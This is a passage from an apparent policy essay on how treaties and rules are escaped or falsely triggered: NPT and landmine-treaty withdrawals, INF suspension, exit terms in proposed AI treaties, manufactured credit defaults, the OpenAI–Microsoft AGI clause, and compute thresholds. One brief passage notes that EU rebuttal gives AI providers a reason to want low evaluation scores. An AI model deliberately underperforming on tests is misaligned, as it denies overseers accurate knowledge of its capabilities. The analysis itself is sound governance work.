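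The response in 2003 was weaker. On April 9, the day before the longer waiting period would have ended, the Security Council met and expressed concern but issued no formal statement. RFE/RL (2003) reports that China and Russia opposed issuing one because they feared it would escalate the crisis. The three governments that had questioned the first notice made no joint statement about the second.

Lawyers disagree about how much more the Council could have done. Bunn and Rhinelander think it may delay, restrict or even forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may judge a state's reasons for leaving but not veto its exit. The United States argued in 2005 that parties had a "sovereign right" to leave, which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with its position when negotiating the treaty.

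Many parties still do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal. The clause gave other states a reason to meet and a deadline, but it could not force them to agree. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than three years after the warning period ended.

### Ukraine and the landmine convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, has a stricter withdrawal clause. Under Article 20, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict" (quoted in JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty*, 2025). A state therefore cannot leave the treaty during a war, when it is most tempted to use mines.

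Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia but were at peace, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, which took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not leave the same way, because Russia was already attacking it. Its president signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but the following month Ukraine gave notice that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention from July 17. Bereziuk reports that parliament approved the suspension until Russia's aggression completely stops.

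Ukraine relied on the rule about a fundamental change of circumstances. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the ministry argued that Russia, which never joined the convention, had gained an advantage by using mines on a massive scale. It said nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence.

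Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) answers that the convention provides for withdrawal but does not mention suspension. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* adds that parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Article 20 also weakens the claim that the change was unforeseeable, because its drafters clearly expected that a party might want to leave during a war. Ukraine could reply that they did not expect an invasion on this scale, but suspension let it stop complying during a war, which Article 20 does not allow a withdrawing party to do.

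Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties rejected the suspension at their next annual meeting. Several, including Norway, Austria and Switzerland, filed formal objections. Their legal position is stronger than Ukraine's, but Ukraine's complaint about fairness is hard to dismiss. Article 20 allowed states that feared an attack to leave but not the state under attack, which gives any government that expects a war a reason to withdraw early.

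### Suspending a treaty because the other side broke it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A party had to give six months' notice to leave. On February 1, 2019, the United States gave notice and announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day. It based the suspension on the general rule that a serious breach by one party allows the other to stop complying.

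The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty, and said that a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, could fly more than 500 kilometres. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaches, including placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles, and, like the United States, it suspended the treaty. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so there were no inspectors to settle the dispute.

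During the six-month notice period, the Pentagon began making parts for its own missiles, and acknowledged that this work would have been inconsistent with the treaty before the suspension. The treaty ended on August 2, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. The notice period gave other states warning, but it did not delay the work that the treaty had prohibited.

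If the American accusation was right, continuing to comply for six months would have rewarded Russia for cheating. But a party can also suspend a treaty over a false or exaggerated accusation, and the treaty will then restrain neither side while they argue. Russia likewise alleged American violations when it announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the now-expired treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

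### The RS-26: a missile tested just beyond the limit

A party could also keep a new ballistic missile outside the INF Treaty with one long test flight, because the treaty defined such a missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. In 2012 Russia reportedly flew its RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, 300 beyond the treaty's upper limit. This made it an intercontinental missile, which the treaty did not ban. Later tests reportedly covered only about 2,000 kilometres. Critics suspected that the long flight had carried a light payload and that Russia wanted the missile for targets in Europe.

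If the critics were right, Russia avoided the INF Treaty rather than evading it, because the United States could observe the tests and the missile met the treaty's definition. American officials did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty with the RS-26. The missile would also have counted towards Russia's limits under New START, so Russia was choosing which treaty applied rather than escaping both.

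The drafters used tested range because radars and satellites can measure how far a missile flies in a test. Outsiders cannot easily establish how far it could fly with a different load. Because the definition was easy to check, it was also easy to plan around, as a compute threshold is.

Russia reportedly shelved the RS-26 in 2018. In November 2024, after the INF Treaty had ended, it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the Oreshnik's design was based on the RS-26. The connection supports the suspicion that the RS-26 suited shorter ranges, but does not prove what Russia intended in 2012.

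### Exits in two proposed AI agreements

The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap training compute, restrict research and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. Finke considers a simpler compute cap among NATO members and China.

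| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| What happens to the chips | The leaving state gives up or disables all its large clusters | No special rule |
| After the exit | Other states may still act to stop dangerous AI development, by force as a last resort | No special rule |

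The two notice periods protect different states. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members and starts building a data center. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so a member that must wait longer than that to respond might fall behind. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

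Scher and colleagues are more worried about the member that leaves. They want a year's notice so that the other members can make sure it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it withdraws. A longer notice period makes the remaining members safer from the departing member but leaves that member more exposed to outsiders.

### What a state keeps when it leaves

A state that leaves an AI treaty may already have the chips for a large training run, because members can use them for permitted work such as running existing models. If it leaves with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With only 16 of those chips, roughly the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, the same run would take almost 500 years. Taking away the chips therefore protects the other states far more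 than adding a few months to the notice period.

After North Korea left the NPT, France proposed in 2004 that any state leaving the treaty should return the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others as a member. Germany wanted all such equipment and know-how to remain under inspection forever. Bunn and Rhinelander doubted that North Korea would have had to give up much, since it had copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably used its own uranium.

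Knowledge would be even harder to recover from a state that left an AI treaty. Finke notes that better algorithms and data would continue to improve models under a compute cap. A state that left could then apply everything its researchers had learned to a much larger training run. MIRI's draft is meant to limit this by banning much of the research, but researchers would still have the knowledge they gained before the ban.

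The duty to give up chips also depends on the cooperation of a government that has just declared its supreme interests to be in danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond the precedents they found, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. If the withdrawing state refused to give up its chips, the others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers. The right to withdraw would then have little value, and a state that foresaw this might build chips in secret instead of giving notice.

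Under MIRI's draft agreement, the Executive Council must approve a surprise inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as China twice held back the Security Council over North Korea. The draft partly compensates by letting the two countries run their own verification programmes, and by letting any party act first in an emergency, subject to later review by the council.

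Scher and colleagues mention technical measures that would need less cooperation when a state withdraws. China and the United States could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. Each government would have to accept that a rival could shut down its AI infrastructure during an unrelated crisis.

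### When a promise is worth breaking

All these notice periods are useful only if the other states can still respond when the period ends. It was fair to assume this for nuclear weapons, since North Korea's first bombs did not allow it to dominate the countries that stayed in the NPT. The assumption may not hold for AI if a state can gain a decisive lead within a few months.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. States usually keep such promises partly because breaking them damages their reputation and invites retaliation. A state with a decisive advantage would have much less to fear from either. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, do whatever was needed to look sincere, and break the promise once it was strong enough.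 Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose power.

One of the more promising proposals is for a state to place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. In a hypothetical example, a state has deposited $500 billion, and a decisive lead is worth $10 trillion to it. The deposit is far too small if breaking the promise is certain to secure the lead. But if the chance of success is only 4 percent, the expected gain is $400 billion, which is less than the deposit, so the state does better to keep its promise.

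Uncertainty therefore makes weak commitments more useful. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may not be technically possible, and that a rival might need reassurance only until it can catch up. But a deposit that is large today could become trivial if AI made the economy grow very quickly, so the deposit would have to grow too.

### Leaving before the duty begins

A treaty could also wait to impose its main duty until AI becomes dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends such a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and could add other measures, and models above the threshold would have to be audited. Members would halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control.

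A treaty that requires laboratories to stop only when they reach a danger point is easier for governments to accept than an immediate halt, but it would make the timing of an exit much more important. Suppose the treaty required 12 months' notice, and a government expected its laboratories to reach the danger point in 18 months. If it gave notice immediately, it could leave six months before it had to stop anything, without breaking the treaty. A shorter notice period would let it wait even longer before giving notice.

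The other members would also learn from its notice that the state expected to be close to the danger point and did not intend to stop. They would have a reason to give notice themselves, and if enough did, few states would still be obliged to halt when the trigger was met.

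## Triggers that fire by technicality

A state can escape a duty by giving notice before the trigger is met. A false trigger does the opposite, imposing a duty on a technicality. False triggers are often accidents, but someone who would profit from the duty and can bring about the condition may do so deliberately. The best-documented deliberate cases come from credit markets, where large payments depend on exactly how a default is defined.

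### Hovnanian's planned default

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. After a default, an auction sets the price of the company's cheapest eligible bond, and the seller pays the difference between that price and the debt's face value. If the bond sells for 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays 60 cents.

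GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held $333 million of swaps on the American homebuilder Hovnanian, according to BloombergQuint's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade* (2018). The swaps were a bet that Hovnanian would default, but in July 2017 the company refinanced over $700 million of debt, and a default began to look unlikely. GSO then offered it a deal. Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint*, from a hedge fund that had sold such swaps, sets out the steps:

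1. GSO would lend Hovnanian money at 5 percent, well below the market rate, to repay $132.5 million of notes.
2. Hovnanian would exchange some of its other notes, mostly GSO's, for cash and new bonds. One of the new bonds would pay only 5 percent and last 22 years.
3. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the old notes, which paid 8 percent.
4. Hovnanian would promise not to pay its subsidiary the interest due on May 1, 2018.

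A missed payment had to reach $1 million to trigger the swaps, and half a year's interest at 8 percent on $26 million is $1.04 million. Hovnanian had nearly half a billion dollars in cash and would go on paying every other bondholder.

The 22-year bond mattered as much as the missed payment. Without it, a default would have earned swap buyers very little, because Hovnanian's existing debt traded close to face value. Analysts expected the new bond to trade at 50 cents on the dollar or less.

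In an invented example, a fund holds $300 million of swaps and gives the company a cheap loan that is worth $60 million to the company and costs the fund the same amount. Leaving out premiums, the results depend on the price of the cheapest bond:

| | Cheapest bond at 98 cents | Cheapest bond at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Swap sellers | Lose $6 million | Lose $150 million |
| Company | Gains $60 million | Gains $60 million |
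| Fund | Loses $54 million | Gains $90 million |

Each column adds up to zero, so the planned default creates no wealth. With the cheap bond, the sellers pay for both the fund's profit and the company's loan. The law firm Kramer Levin described the Hovnanian deal the same way, with GSO passing on part of its gain as favorable financing.

### Why the swaps did not pay out

Solus sued, alleging market manipulation. In January 2018 a judge declined to block the deal because Solus had not shown irreparable harm, according to GSO's lawyers, Friedman Kaplan (2018). In April, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American derivatives regulator, warned that such defaults "may constitute market manipulation" (CFTC, *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events*, 2018). They pointed out that traders price swaps assuming that companies try to avoid defaulting.

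Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1 as planned. The lawsuit then ended in a settlement, and at the end of the month Hovnanian announced that it had paid the missing interest. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) explains that the settlement released the company from its promise not to pay, so no default occurred for the purposes of the swaps. BloombergQuint (2018) reports that Hovnanian kept GSO's financing and said it was confident it had acted properly throughout.

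The deal has a reasonable defense. Hovnanian disclosed the planned non-payment months in advance, its outside bondholders lost nothing, and the swap contracts defined default without regard to the reason for a missed payment. The sellers were professionals who had accepted that definition. Solus answered that nobody could price home insurance if owners were free to burn down their own houses. It also complained that Hovnanian had warned only that the missed payment "may" trigger swaps, without revealing that GSO owned them. Solus has the better argument about the swaps' purpose, but the wording of the contracts favored GSO.

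An earlier Blackstone deal with the gambling company Codere did pay out. Codere's bonds sold for 54.5 cents on the dollar in the auction, so each swap paid 45.5 cents. The default was arranged, but the swaps insured against a real danger. BloombergQuint's *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again* points out that Codere remained a very risky borrower after the missed payment.

### The 2019 change to the standard contract

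The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which publishes the standard contract terms, amended them in July 2019. Under the new "credit deterioration requirement", a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. ISDA's guidance lists signs that a default may fail this test, such as the company missing payments only on debt held by its own affiliates. Hovnanian's planned default would almost certainly have failed it. Another change reduces the benefit of creating a deeply discounted bond to raise the payout.

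The new terms took effect on January 27, 2020, and over 1,300 firms had agreed to apply them to existing swaps too, according to Clifford Chance. But the terms require someone to judge a company's financial condition, whereas previously it was enough to check whether a payment had arrived. Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* warns that this may make decisions more subjective and uncertain.

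### Windstream and a two-year-old breach

Windstream, an American telecommunications company, got around a promise to its lenders, and a creditor later used that against it. When the company issued $700 million of notes in 2013, it promised that neither it nor certain subsidiaries would sell property and lease it back, except under specified conditions. A sale and leaseback can hurt lenders because the company gives up assets and takes on years of rent.

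In 2015, Windstream's subsidiaries transferred much of their cable network to a new property company, which leased it to Windstream's parent. The parent had no operations of its own. The subsidiaries kept using the network and funded the rent, about $650 million a year. On paper, however, the parent leased the network, not the subsidiaries that had transferred it. Windstream's former general counsel admitted at trial that one reason for having only the parent sign the lease was to avoid "a clear violation" of the promise, according to the judge's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Furman, 2019).

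The hedge fund Aurelius bought its position after the 2015 deal. By September 2017 it owned more than a quarter of the notes, enough to give formal notice of default. Windstream had 60 days to cure the breach. Instead, it issued more than $560 million of new notes to investors who would vote to forgive the breach, even though holders of fewer than 30 percent of the old notes agreed to forgive it.

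In February 2019, Furman ruled that the subsidiaries were in substance leasing the network, regardless of who had signed the lease. Windstream had told regulators in nine states that the subsidiaries would lease the network back, and he held the company to those statements. He also found the vote invalid, rejected the argument that Aurelius had waited too long, and awarded the fund about $310 million. The ruling put Windstream in default on its other debts too, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days later, according to Debevoise's *Indenture Breach Ruling leads to Windstream Bankruptcy* (2019).

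BloombergQuint's *Hedge Fund Titans Aurelius and Elliott Clash in Distressed Deal* reports that other investors believed Aurelius also owned swaps that would pay if Windstream defaulted. The size of any such position is not public. As a made-up example, suppose a creditor has $300 million of a company's notes and $600 million of swaps, and bankruptcy cuts the value of the notes to 40 cents on the dollar. The creditor loses $180 million on the notes and gains $360 million on the swaps, so it has little reason to accept a compromise that would save the company. Milbank's *Net Short Lender Disenfranchisement* calls this kind of conduct "net short debt activism". One response, as the title suggests, is to take votes away from lenders who would gain from a default.

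In *Aurelius Responds to Windstream's Statement Regarding Court Decision* (2019), Aurelius Capital Management blamed Windstream for playing "fast and loose with its noteholders in 2015", hoping that nobody would hold it to account. Aurelius added that settling would have cost less than Windstream spent on its exchange offer and the lawsuit. A critic in Credit Slips' *CDS Strikes Again (Aurelius and Windstream)* (2019) objected that the court had given Aurelius protection that the original buyers of the notes had failed to negotiate.

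The ruling supports Aurelius on the main point. Furman considered economic substance only to decide whether the subsidiaries "leased" the network in the ordinary meaning of the word, and said that he was enforcing the contract's plain terms. Windstream had done what it promised not to do, so this was not a false trigger like Hovnanian. The complaint that the breach was "technical" is mostly that the consequence was out of proportion, since a two-year-old dispute over a lease made all the notes payable at once.

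The committee that decides when swaps pay reached a different conclusion about the same debt. It consists of ten dealers and five investors, some of whom may have had money at stake. In December 2017 it found unanimously that Windstream had not failed to pay. It reached the same result after the ruling, probably because swap rules disregard events more than 60 days before a request to the committee (Jones Day, 2019). The bankruptcy did trigger the swaps, but too late for buyers whose protection had already expired.

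### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, contained a trigger that one party could have declared met for commercial gain. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

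That definition is too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later versions. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were owed, about $100 billion. A popular chatbot might eventually meet that test without being able to do most jobs. Competition might also keep prices so low that a system able to do most jobs would fail it.

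Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, and a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). They replaced those terms six months later (Microsoft, 2026).

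| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

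Under the October terms, OpenAI could still gain from declaring AGI, but less than before. If it owed Microsoft $8 billion a year, for example, having AGI verified a year earlier would have saved it $8 billion. Microsoft would have benefited from a later verification. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI on a technicality, although the companies did not publish the definition the panel would have applied.

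Under the April terms, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. That reading is very likely right about the payments, but the announcement does not mention AGI, so it does not expressly repeal every part of the clause. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI under any version of the clause, so the case shows an incentive to trigger it but does not show that OpenAI tried to.

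### Compute thresholds that cover harmless models

Compute thresholds can accidentally cover models that don't pose the risk the thresholds were meant to address. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. The drafters worried that a fairly small specialized model might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin, but the lower threshold also covered models for developing medicines or studying evolution.

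Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 22 times the order's threshold for biological models, though the order was no longer in force. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model was poor at predicting such sequences. Further training on viral genomes might restore some of that ability, so a report to the government could still have been useful. But officials could not have learned from the amount of compute whether the developers had removed the dangerous data.

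The order mainly required developers to report on their training, security and safety tests, so a false trigger would have done little harm. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant stopping research.

The EU AI Act has a procedure for correcting false triggers. When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model has passed 10²⁵ training operations, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

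The act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so providers of models that have fallen behind should have the best arguments for rebutting the presumption. There may soon be many such models. If 200 models exceed the threshold and only 20 are near the frontier, providers of the other 180 could all try to rebut it. The Commission would then have to examine the models one by one, which a simple threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

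Rebuttal also gives a provider a reason to want low test scores, so the provider has little incentive to find the prompts and tools that would bring out its model's best performance. The Commission would need its own tests, or an outside evaluator, to check a claim that the model is weak.

Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 gives developers no way to rebut its threshold, although its duties are lighter. Precautionary "cannot rule out" ratings differ from these triggers because the company knows that the danger is unproven.

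### Who would gain from tripping a pause

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of anyone deliberately setting off an AI pause trigger when the danger was absent, though several parties could have a reason to try.

A rival would gain customers and time if a leading laboratory had to stop. It could pay for a study designed to produce an alarming result, or file complaints that rely on the most literal reading of the laboratory's policy. At present it would have trouble forcing a pause this way, because companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, and only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. No competitor has the power that Aurelius had over Windstream. An agreement that required a halt whenever an outsider reported a certain test result would make it much easier for a rival to force a pause.

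An evaluator might also benefit from a triggered pause, since a dramatic finding attracts attention and a pause creates demand for more testing. But an evaluator that raises false alarms loses credibility, and perhaps its access to the next model. Evaluators that depend on laboratories for access or income also have a reason to raise too few alarms.

The developer has the most control over the trigger and the most varied motives. Declaring a model dangerous can advertise its power, excuse a late product, or justify keeping it from competitors who would train on its outputs. A developer could also declare that a rival's model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, which is one of the conditions under which OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its own safeguards. These motives don't prove that a company's warning is insincere. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, for example, brought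 the company publicity but also extra costs and restrictions on what most customers could do.

Investors who bet against a laboratory's shares are the closest match to GSO. They could profit from a pause, and could pay for the tests or lawsuits that might bring one about. The bet would be risky because nobody can be sure how a share price will respond to a pause. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay. A swap buyer, by contrast, can calculate what a default will pay.

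## Drafting rules that are harder to avoid

Regulators of banks, mergers, securities and exports have dealt with avoidance for decades, and people who draft AI rules could borrow their methods. Each method has a drawback, since some also cover people who were not avoiding anything and others leave more to an official's judgment.

### Cash deposits just under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. To stop customers from splitting a large deposit, the rules require banks to add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day. This requires no evidence of motive, but a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday still stays below the threshold.

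In 1986, Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures a transaction, or helps to structure one, "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal. As a result, they had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress removed the requirement in September 1994. Prosecutors must now show that the customer split the money, knew that banks report large cash transactions, and meant to prevent a report. They do not have to show that the money came from crime.

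The purpose requirement protects innocent people only if somebody checks the purpose. A shop might deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance covers only that much cash, and its bank records would look like a money launderer's. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the watchdog for the American tax agency, found that investigators relied mainly on deposit patterns and usually interviewed owners only after seizing their money. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 cases where the money was legal. In 43 of the 54 investigations where owners gave realistic explanations, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered them. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the money was legal in 91 percent of the 278 sampled investigations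 where its source was clear.

The tax agency answered that it had legal authority for the seizures and that local federal prosecutors had directed most of the cases. In October 2014, the agency stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring then fell from 171 in one fiscal year to 22 in the next.

A structuring offence for AI would run into the same problem, because a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, like a $9,900 deposit, looks suspicious even when there is an innocent reason for its size. An agency that inferred avoidance from the number alone would accuse the imaginary developer Alder, which needed no more compute, as well as Birch, which stopped early to escape its duties.

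### Mergers that stay below the filing threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. Under its anti-avoidance rule, section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), regulators disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the act to "the substance of the transaction". The rule does not make avoidance a crime. In one of its examples, a seller transfers 20 hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the notification threshold, but the rule treats them as one sale of $60 million, which is above it.

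The rule led to a record penalty in July 2026. Edwards Lifesciences had bought a medical device maker, JC Medical, from Genesis MedTech in 2024 for $115 million plus milestone payments. The filing threshold was $119.5 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Edwards had also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis as part of the deal. One day after the purchase, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor, the sort of plan that advance notice is meant to reveal. Edwards and Genesis together paid $12 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law.

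The case depended on the side investment. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis written before the settlement, argues that companies may set a price just below the threshold even if their only reason is to avoid filing, because the buyer really has bought less than the threshold amount.

If that is right, a similar rule for AI would cover a large training run disguised as smaller ones, such as when two sister companies each put 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations into the same model. It would not cover a run that is really smaller, such as Birch's, which ended below the threshold. To cover Birch, lawmakers would have to change what they measure.

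Companies also find it hard to predict when regulators will apply the rule. FTC staff ask whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, so a sound business reason is no defence under their test. Toshiba urgently needed the money from selling its medical business to Canon before its financial year ended in March 2016, so the companies used a structure that delivered it before they filed. They later paid $2.5 million each. HSF Kramer thinks the staff's test is too simple, and that a deal with real economic substance should be safe unless there are signs of subterfuge.

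The disagreement matters for AI companies. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired many of its key employees. Neither a nonexclusive licence nor hiring requires a filing. Two senators suggested that Nvidia had chosen this structure to escape review, and the FTC's top antitrust official said deals of this type appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). HSF Kramer answers that Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. The earlier cases support the law firm, since they involved hidden agents, early payment or shares that later changed hands. But if Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review, the deal would fail the staff's test.

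### Schemes to avoid disclosing a stake

The securities rule requires more evidence. Under rule 13d-3(b) (*Determination of beneficial owner*, Code of Federal Regulations), an investor who uses a trust, proxy, contract or other device to avoid owning shares counts as their owner if doing so was "part of a plan or scheme to evade the reporting requirements". The trial judge in the CSX case applied the rule to a hedge fund's swaps.

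Proving a scheme takes time, and the SEC's abandoned proposal on cash-settled derivatives would have made that proof unnecessary. According to the Federal Register (2023), opponents objected that the proposed standard was unclear, would require complex daily calculations, and would produce filings that misled readers into thinking investors had votes they did not have. The scheme rule burdens fewer innocent investors, but it usually works only after the evasion has happened.

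### Catch-all controls and "is informed" letters

Export control lists describe goods by their technical specifications, so a supplier can redesign a product to fall outside them. Catch-all controls cover unlisted goods if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as making missiles or chemical weapons. Under American rules, an exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately ignores warning signs.

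The Bureau of Industry and Security can also inform a company by letter that a particular product, customer or use now requires a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect without public consultation. In August 2022, the Bureau used one to require licences for Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before the first public rule on such chips. The government used the same kind of notice for the H20 in 2025.

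A letter is the fastest way to respond to a redesign, but it gives officials a lot of power over individual companies. In May 2025, the bureau told the leading makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, as part of a trade deal. The companies had lost sales over a restriction that seems to have been leverage in trade talks. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling until it gets one too.

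The closest equivalent in AI law is the European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold, which is slower than a letter.

### Duties that rise gradually

In the earlier invented example, developers that wanted up to 120 units of compute shrank their runs to 100 to avoid $20 million of safety work. Suppose the work instead costs $200,000 for every unit above 100, reaching $20 million at 200 units. A developer that cuts *x* units then gains, in millions of dollars:

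0.2*x* − 0.05*x*²

This is largest when *x* is 2, so no developer cuts more than two units. That almost removes the incentive to shrink, but a developer with 120 units now owes only $4 million of safety work instead of $20 million. Some safeguards are also hard to buy in part, so a developer that spends a fifth of the money on protecting its model's weights may get less than a fifth of the protection.

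The date of measurement needs as much care as the amount. Large institutions used to report most stakes above 5 percent only if they still held them at the end of the year, though they had to report stakes above 10 percent sooner. The SEC noted in the Federal Register that institutions could avoid reporting by selling shares just before the year ended. Some opponents said the SEC had not shown that this happened, but it moved the test to the end of each quarter.

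### Several measures joined by "or"

A developer can often lower its compute use by spending more money, and vice versa. For example, paying people to write training data uses no compute but costs more than generating the data with a model, which uses a lot. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) therefore recommends that cost and compute trigger duties separately. It also recommends counting the training of teacher models and treating formal partners as one developer.

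Adding a measure catches more dangerous models but also produces more false triggers. Suppose developers train 500 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Each of two tests detects 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones, and the tests' errors are unrelated.

| Trigger | Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | Harmless models flagged, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
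| One test | 16 | 48 |
| Either test | 19 | 91 |
| Both tests | 13 | 5 |

Joining the two tests with "or" catches three more dangerous models than a single test, but also flags 43 more harmless ones. Those extra false alarms are acceptable if the duty is to file a report, but much harder to justify if it is to stop work for months. A sensible compromise would let either test trigger a closer examination and make the pause depend on what the examination finds. In practice, the second test would add less than the table suggests, because a model that is cheap to train usually uses little compute, so the cost and compute tests would often misclassify the same models.

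### Presumptions and thresholds that move

A rebuttable presumption, like the EU AI Act's for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records. Lawmakers could use one against split training runs by presuming that companies that take turns training one model are a single developer unless they prove otherwise. The seizures of bank deposits suggest that the government should hear the rebuttal before it imposes a penalty.

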